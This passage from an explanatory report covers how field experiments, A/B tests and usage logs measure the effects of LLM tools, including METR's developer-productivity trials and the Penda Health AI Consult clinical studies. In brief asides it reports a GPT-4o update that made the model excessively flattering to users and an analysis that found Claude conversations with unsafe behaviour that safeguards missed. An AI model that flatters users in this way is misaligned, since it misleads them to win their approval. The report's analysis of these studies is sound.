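| Artefactual field experiment | The group in question | Contrived | Yes | Practising doctors write notes from recordings |
| Framed field experiment | The group in question | Natural | Yes | Doctors agree to join a study and use the program with their own patients |
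| Natural field experiment | The group in question | Natural | No | The hospital switches the program on for half its doctors and compares its usual records |

Under this scheme, the experiments in which physicians diagnosed written cases were artefactual field experiments. Stol and Fitzgerald classify experiments by setting, so they would call these laboratory experiments and count only the framed and natural types as field experiments.

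People may behave differently when they know someone is watching. In one study, List sent buyers to a sports card show and found that the relationship between price and quality changed sharply depending on whether the sellers knew about the study. A doctor in a framed experiment might likewise check the program's drafts more carefully than usual.

People who know about a study can also refuse to join it, so a framed experiment includes only volunteers. A natural field experiment avoids this problem by including people without asking them, but doing so raises an ethical problem. List replies that companies and governments impose untested changes on people every day, and that people at least learn from an experiment what the changes do. This argument is good for testing two layouts of a web page, but weaker for medical care, where patients expect to have a say in their treatment.

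### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise tasks, workers, customers or whole sites. If a coin toss decides whether a doctor uses an LLM in each consultation, every doctor works both with and without it. Differences between quick and slow doctors then largely cancel out, and a small number of doctors may be enough. Assigning each doctor to one condition for several months suits a tool that takes practice, but it requires more doctors because they differ so much from one another. A company that answers questions by chat might randomly assign some customers to an LLM and others to a person.

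Any of these designs can suffer from spillover, where one participant's assignment affects another's results. A doctor with the program might show a colleague in the control group a better way to lay out a note. The colleague's notes would improve, and the comparison would understate the program's benefit. Spillover can also exaggerate the benefit, for example if doctors with the program go home early and colleagues in the control group have to work longer to see patients who arrive late.

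Randomising whole clinics keeps the two groups apart, but it makes the estimate less precise because doctors in the same clinic tend to have similar results. If each clinic has m doctors and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with individual assignment. With 20 doctors per clinic and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so 400 doctors provide about as much information as 205 assigned individually.

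The condition that rules out spillover also requires a single, well-defined version of the treatment. This is hard to guarantee with an LLM because the developer may update the model during the trial. The result is then an average across model versions, some of which may no longer be available.

### When people ignore their assignment

Suppose the hospital gives the program to 100 doctors and only 60 use it. Comparing those 60 with everybody else would undo the randomisation, because the doctors chose whether to use it. Researchers therefore usually compare all 100 doctors with those who weren't given the program. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis.

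If 60 of the 100 doctors use the program and it saves each of them 20 minutes a day, the average saving across all 100 is 12 minutes. This average is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the program for everyone, since some doctors will ignore it then too. To estimate the saving for users, the researcher divides the difference in results (12 minutes) by the difference in use (0.6), which gives 20 minutes. This assumes that receiving the program affects doctors only through their use of it.

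Doctors in the control group may use a similar program on their own. If 10 of 100 do, the difference in use falls to 50 percentage points and the average difference in time falls to 10 minutes. Dividing 10 minutes by 0.5 still gives 20 minutes, but the smaller average difference is harder to distinguish from chance.

Comparing people by the group they were assigned to works only if the researcher can measure everyone's results. If the busiest doctors stop reporting their hours when they don't get the program, the control group's average workday will look shorter than it is.

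### Do online A/B tests escape the trade-off?

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users one version of a product and the rest another, usually without telling them. These tests are natural field experiments, and List notes that firms such as Google, Amazon and Netflix run thousands of them. An LLM developer could compare two models in a million real conversations. Such a test seems to combine many participants, precise data and ordinary conditions, which McGrath thought no study could do.

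List argues that laboratory researchers control what participants face but have to accept whoever volunteers, while researchers running natural field experiments can study everyone who would have been there anyway but have to accept the conditions. In the A/B test, the developer decides who gets which model, but users may share an account, use a rival chatbot at the same time or leave without giving a reason. The result also applies only to that company's users at that time, and List treats generalising beyond them as a separate problem.

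Another weakness of field experiments is that a company's logs record whether users return or press a thumbs-up button, but seldom whether an answer was right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company said that users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the new version.

A/B tests reduce the trade-off between control and realism for digital services when the logs record the outcomes that matter. They would help the hospital much less, because it has perhaps two hundred doctors and wants to know about patients' health.

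### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a framed field experiment by METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI systems. The 16 participants had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, which publish their code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and their maintainers had strict standards for accepting changes.

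Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Nearly all the tasks were then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent revising code after another developer had reviewed it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

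The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%, according to METR, 2026). The simple averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts who knew the design but not the result predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers were wrong about AI's effect, but they knew roughly which tasks would take long. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

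In an article on how it presented the results, METR calls this overestimate a more robust finding than the slowdown. One end of the interval for the slowdown is close to no effect, but the whole interval is far from the 20% saving the developers estimated.

The screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and somewhat more with nothing happening on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible influences on the result and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown:

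- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.

The experiment was too small to test these explanations separately, so they remain suggestions.

The developers reported their own times and knew when they had used AI, which could have introduced error. But people who believe a tool makes them faster would be more likely to underreport their time with it, which would hide a slowdown. The analysis also grouped tasks by whether AI was allowed, not by whether developers used it. Developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings, so the slowdown from actually using it may have been somewhat larger than 19%. The more serious limitation is that 16 experts working on their own mature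 projects can't represent programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading the result that way.

### The second experiment and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomised each one.

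The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the published data, estimates the time saved across the whole sample at 6%.

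METR considers these data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. During 2025, many developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task, and more of them refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they had held some back. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

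METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. It believes this contributed to the refusals, but attributes them mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. List's model of who joins an experiment helps explain how pay and expectations interact. People join if taking part, including the pay, is worth more to them than staying out. In a drug trial, staying out usually means going without the drug, so the people who expect to benefit most are the keenest to join. Developers who stayed out of METR's experiment could use AI for everything, so those who expected to benefit most from AI had more reason to stay out.

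Suppose AI is worth x dollars an hour to a developer. Joining the experiment then costs the developer x/2 dollars an hour, because about half the work is randomly assigned to be done without AI. If nothing else matters, pay of $150 an hour attracts everyone for whom AI is worth less than $300 an hour, while $50 attracts only those for whom it is worth less than $100. Lower pay and better AI therefore both keep out the developers AI helps most.

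Missing tasks distort the result in the same way. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on half of their tasks and by 50% on the other half, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds every task with a 50% saving, the measured saving will be only 10%. Analysing the results by assigned group can't correct this, because the withheld tasks were never assigned to a group. Other tasks went missing after assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

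Even the recorded times were doubtful, because a developer who sets an agent to work and works on another task while waiting has no obvious way to divide the time between the two. Some developers also said that their finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. The withheld tasks and the refusals both support this, although errors in the recorded times could bias the estimates in either direction. To gauge how much selection could matter, TFD estimated the saving separately for tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour (12%) and for the rest (5%). If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and these were the ones AI helps most, the overall saving would be 20% rather than 6%. TFD chose these assumptions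 to favour a large saving, and nobody can check them against tasks that developers never submitted.

### Finding another comparison

METR proposed six ways forward, three of which are other kinds of experiment. People might agree to work without AI for a while if experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but the control group would have to give up AI completely, so even more people might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent withholding, but participants would not have chosen the work being studied.

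The other proposals do not need a control group. METR could observe how developers use AI, as it has done by examining 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code. It could also survey people about how much they gain from AI, as METR (2026) did, or test agents with no person involved.

The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gives a model additional training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

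Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so the people who value it most had less reason to decline to take part. But the experiment measures only how much better one model is than another, not how much either adds to what people could do alone. It also covers only one of the many tasks in a researcher's ordinary week.

### Three companies and 400 social scientists

Earlier experiments in companies had found that AI made developers more productive. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three that began in 2022 and 2023, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave randomly chosen developers a code-completion tool, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Across 4,867 developers, using the tool raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and so a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced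 developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. Developers now have agents that can do far more than complete lines, so the size of this gain is mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of one of those agents in a different profession. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Over the six months from March 2026, those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

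The trial measures the effect of offering access to the agent. Some researchers in the control group also used AI, and the offer changed the behaviour of only a minority of researchers. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. For data cleaning, the figures were 34% and 25%. The effect on researchers who took up the agent may therefore be larger than the average effect.

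Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, but productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools. Random assignment may soon be difficult here too, because regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists surveyed doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October.

### Why the results differ

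Completing 26% more tasks in the same time means spending 21% less time on each, so the companies' developers gained about as much as METR's first participants lost. Better tools can't explain this difference, because the gain came from the older tool. Better tools are a more likely explanation for the change between METR's two experiments, since participants told METR they were working faster. But the tasks and most of the participants also changed.

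Experience probably explains part of the contrast. Code completion can give a new employee knowledge that a colleague of five years already has, and Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks that developers knew well. METR's second experiment does not fully fit this explanation. Its new recruits included people on smaller and newer projects, where AI might be expected to help more, but their estimated saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

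The tasks also differed. In the 2022 Copilot experiment, everyone wrote a small new program, while the developers in METR's first experiment had to change large, old programs without breaking anything and satisfy reviewers who cared about style and documentation.

Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, mainly through pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. Becker and colleagues object to such measures because a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. In their own experiment, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour that they had forecast a task would take. A researcher who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

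Timing a fixed list of tasks can also mislead. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) explains that an estimate based on the tasks people did before AI might understate the benefit, because it leaves out work people can switch to now that AI has made it faster. But counting all the time saved on the new work would exaggerate the benefit. If an agent takes one hour to build a tool that would otherwise have taken ten, the developer gains nine hours' worth of value only if the tool was worth ten hours of work to begin with.

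Faster work at one stage may also leave the final output unchanged. The social scientists, for example, started more projects but did not produce more papers. Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which studied 718 firms without random assignment. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviewing the code took longer, so software output did not rise as much.

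## What did one clinical tool show under three kinds of study?

In medicine, as in programming, a tool can improve one stage of the work without improving the final result, the patient's health. AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes, is a useful case because researchers have examined it at several stages. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, first audited the tool's advice. Researchers later studied the notes clinicians wrote with it, and then their patients' outcomes.

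Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, the clinician pressed a button to get feedback. Since January 2025 the tool has run in the background. Whenever the clinician completes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4o in all the 2025 research) and displays a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician may open, and red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician makes every decision and can leave a red warning unresolved.

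### The audit of 100 cases

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit by Penda's quality team. The team drew 100 cases at random from the early use of the first version and scored the feedback from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and none was rated harmful. The team could not score the remaining case because the clinician had written too little.

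Finding no harm in 99 cases doesn't rule harm out. By a common rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate of harm is 3 divided by the number of cases, or about 3% here. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate in a larger review. Trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the redesign, and found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, or 7.8%. Of these, 67 made it into the final record. In 118 cases, the clinician's first notes had contained a risk that was gone after the feedback.

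If 7.8% was the true rate, the audit had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harm in 99 cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Penda's staff were judging their own employer's tool, which may have made them lenient.

The audit was more useful for showing how clinicians used the tool. They asked for feedback in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically.

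### Nearly 40,000 visits

Penda introduced the new version as a quality improvement project, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. It randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. After some had left the company, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Patients saw whoever was on duty. The project was therefore a randomised field experiment that randomised clinicians rather than patients.

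Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and the writing. Both had an interest in a favourable result, but the raters did not know about the tool or which group each record came from.

The 108 raters, 29 of them from Kenya, scored a random sample of 5,666 records on a five-point scale, with 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

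A treatment error in more than half of all visits is a very high rate. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the high starting rates and the unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Agreement between raters on whether the same record contained an error was also low, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Because the raters were blinded, however, their disagreements would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

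The larger problem is that the raters saw only what clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician examines a child properly but doesn't record it, a rater may count an error. A reminder to record the exam would remove that error without changing the child's care. When GPT-4.1 rated the records in place of physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had already checked the notes during the visit.

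The benefit seems to have depended on persuading clinicians to act on the warnings. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as the control group, for whom the software generated the warnings but did not display them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each how they compared with their peers. The share of these clinicians' visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, against 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, although the intervals overlap and Penda also made the software faster in that first month.

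Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those seen by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen by clinicians without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

### The trial with patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patients' health began four days after the quality improvement project ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of a clinician's patients were in the same group. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 of them in the main analysis.

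This study was more independent than the previous one. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a non-profit health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers, however, held stock options in Penda.

Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians, also blinded, judged each reported event. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) listed fewer return visits and less emergency care as the aim in March, before the first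 patient enrolled, so the researchers did not choose this goal after seeing the data.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool more clearly improved the notes. Blinded physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. For example, if 70% of notes without the tool had an appropriate diagnosis, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% of notes with it did.

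### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, giving a raw odds ratio of 1.08 when calculated from the counts alone. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians gives an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool. The two groups of patients were spread very unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the control group, while Pipeline saw 2% of the tool group and 13% of the control group.

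An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results removes the distortion.

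Something similar probably happened in the trial. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted figure is still the better one to use, since the clinics were so unbalanced. Randomising separately within each clinic, as Penda had done for the earlier study, would have made the result depend less on the adjustment.

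NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio. Eight more patients had a treatment failure in the tool group than in the comparison group, though readers could take the 23% to mean that fewer did. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the adjusted effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

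### How many patients such a trial needs

The trial did not show that the tool has no effect on patients. Its interval includes a large benefit as well as a slight harm, mainly because so few treatments failed. Researchers can work out in advance how many patients they need to detect a given effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, the number of patients in each group is approximately

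n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the trial would have an 80% chance of producing a significant difference if the effect is real.

Suppose the tool cuts failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is close to what an odds ratio of 0.77 implies. The part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148, or about 0.0344. The squared difference is 0.005², or 0.000025. Multiplying 7.84 by 0.0344 and dividing by 0.000025 gives about 10,800 patients in each group.

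That number must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, the same correction as for doctors in the same clinic. Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and r is the correlation between the results of patients who share a clinician. With 90 patients per clinician and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 89 × 0.01, or about 1.9. Each group then needs about 20,400 patients, and the whole trial would need about 450 clinicians, more than four times as many as took part.

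Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate doubles the difference in this example, and the required number of patients shrinks as the square of the difference grows. The formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. The researchers multiplied this by 1.5 for clustering, which implies a correlation of about 0.006, and allowed for losing 10% of patients. These adjustments bring the total to about 7,700 patients, and the researchers aimed for 9,000.

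The trial was therefore large enough to detect the effect it was planned around, but expecting the tool to halve treatment failures was optimistic. Few advice tools are likely to do that, especially when many failures have causes outside the clinic. If the true effect was a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and the correlation was 0.01, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference.

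Deaths and hospital admissions matter more to patients than return visits, but they are rarer still. They occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says that detecting modest effects on such events might take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulties.

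### Better notes or better care?

The trial could not detect a modest benefit because failures were rare. The actual benefit may also have been small.

One explanation is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. About 60% of patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, and a more accurate diagnosis makes little difference to a cold. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, gives this explanation in the University of Birmingham announcement. It is plausible and fits the low failure rate in both groups.

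Slow diseases pose the opposite problem, because two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy whose illness looked like a cold. AI Consult pointed out his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. If she had missed it, the boy might well have seemed fine when the research assistants phoned on day 14. The trial could easily have missed this kind of benefit, though one story can't show how often it occurs.

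Return visits also depend on what patients expect. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given medicines that physicians judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for an antibiotic they wanted but didn't need. If the tool leads clinicians to refuse requests for unnecessary antibiotics, it could improve care and also increase return visits.

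Another possible reason is that clinicians did not follow the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to know how it performs in routine care. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool spent about three minutes longer per visit than their colleagues. They may have responded to more of the warnings in that study, although the two studies may have measured time differently.

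Clinicians acted on at least part of the advice in more than three quarters of the cases, so ignored advice can't be the whole explanation. The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and some of the control group had probably used AI Consult in the study that had just ended. If clinicians in the control group had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged, the comparison would understate the tool's value.

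The remaining explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Some of the trial's other measures recorded what clinicians did rather than how well they described it, and these hardly changed. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The tool did not clearly improve the prescribing of malaria drugs, the detection of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Most of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

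The better ratings are strong evidence of better documentation but weaker evidence of better care, because the reviewers had never met the patients. Agweyu and colleagues take the ratings as strong evidence of both.

### A second test, with a doctor who saw the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study to overcome this limitation. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports data on 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, collected between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. This produced two plans for every patient, one without the LLM's help and one with it.

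A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the doctor rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. No patient received care based on the LLM's advice, so unlike the Kenyan trial, the study could not measure how the advice affected patients' health. But the doctor knew things about the patient that the health worker might have missed or left out of the record.

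The study could be fairly small because it compared two plans for every patient. According to the analysis plan (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*), the researchers would collect data until the grant ran out, at around 500 patients. Because of a software error, doctors in the first weeks always saw the unassisted plan first, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the 450 or so patients whose plans they rated after the researchers fixed the error.

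The health workers liked the feedback. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%, and for 95% of patients they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. The doctors saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans. With the LLM's help, that share was 0.9 percentage points lower, with an interval from 4.0 points lower to 2.2 points higher. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests that doctors considered useless rose by about a quarter.

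Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. The researchers had selected these patients because the doctors had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. The two groups reached different conclusions about the same patients.

| Judges | Assisted plan less harmful | Unassisted plan less harmful | Fall in plans with an error |
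|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the records | 38% | 13% | 15.8 points |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 34% | 41% | 3.6 points |

Chance may explain part of the gap, since there were only 59 patients. Much of the rest seems to come from patients with high blood pressure. The LLM often led health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians valued this more than the doctors did. The academic physicians had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the doctors had spoken to the patients and may have known that the patients would not keep taking the medicine. Either way, the academic physicians' ratings resemble the better ratings of notes in Kenya, where reviewers also worked only from records.

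To check the LLM's effect without relying on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a clinician had asked for them. They found 49 patients with anaemia. The health workers had ordered an anaemia test for four of these patients before seeing the LLM's feedback and for five afterwards, although the feedback led them to add 27 anaemia tests in all. It also led them to drop some unnecessary malaria tests. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions did not change significantly.

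Abaluck and colleagues then used GPT-5 to classify the advice. The LLM had suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, 53% of which would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good advice. Part of the problem was that they had recorded too little about the patient, but giving the LLM the doctor's description of the symptoms improved its suggestions only a little. Coaching the health workers to follow more of the advice, as Penda had done with its clinicians, would probably have changed many more plans in Kano without making them much better.

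## What can be learned from real use without random assignment?

The studies in Kenya and Nigeria took grants, research assistants and months of planning. Most organisations that adopt an LLM don't run such studies, but they do have records of its use and staff with opinions about it. Researchers can use these to study ordinary work, often on a very large scale. But because the researchers did not decide who used the model, something other than the model may explain what they find.

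| Form | What researchers at the hospital would observe | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often doctors open the notes program and what they do with its drafts | Habit, orders from above, or repeated attempts after poor drafts |
| Before-and-after comparison | Doctors' working hours before and after the program arrived | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Staggered rollout | Changes in hours at clinics with the program and at clinics still waiting for it | Anything else that changed only at the clinics that went first |
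| Case study and interviews | How one clinic works with the program, and why | An unusual clinic, or unusual people who agreed to talk |
| Self-report | How much time doctors think they save | Faulty memory, enthusiasm, or a wrong guess about work without the program |

### What usage logs record

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. An LLM labelled the messages by topic, whether they concerned work, and whether the user wanted information or advice, a finished product such as an email, or neither. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for about 4%.

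To protect privacy, software removed personal details from users' messages before the LLM labelled them, and no researcher read the messages. When the researchers linked usage to people's occupations, they worked in a closed system that released only totals for groups of at least 100 users. Because of these precautions, nobody could check the labels against the messages, so the researchers tested their method on a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share.

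About 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. People who keep coming back to a free service presumably get something from it, but the message count doesn't measure how much, because it also rises when a poor answer makes someone ask again. Logs also lack a control group. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a headache might have learned as much from a search engine, which is what most of the control group in the Oxford experiment used.

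Logs are better at showing what people do with a model, including uses its developer didn't expect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of conversations with Claude that found unsafe behaviour the existing safeguards were not designed to catch.

### Before and after

Suppose the hospital's doctors spent an average of 60 minutes a day on notes in January, got the program in February, and spent 45 minutes in March. The program may have saved them 15 minutes a day, or they may have had fewer patients because flu season had ended.

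OpenAI ran into this problem when it measured its own research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as researchers made more use of the company's coding agent, Codex. But the researchers also had much more computing power by then, which allows more experiments with or without an agent's help.

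A longer record helps, because researchers can compare new figures with the earlier trend as well as the earlier level. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR did this for Anthropic. Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Comparing with the trend rules out causes that had been growing steadily all along, but not a second change that came at about the same time as the better agents. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment.

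### Comparing changes in a staggered rollout

Organisations often introduce a tool in stages because they can't train everyone at once. The people still waiting can then serve as a control group. Suppose some of the hospital's clinics got the notes program in February and the others in June.

| | January | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the program from February | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | −15 |
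| Clinics still waiting | 70 minutes | 62 minutes | −8 |

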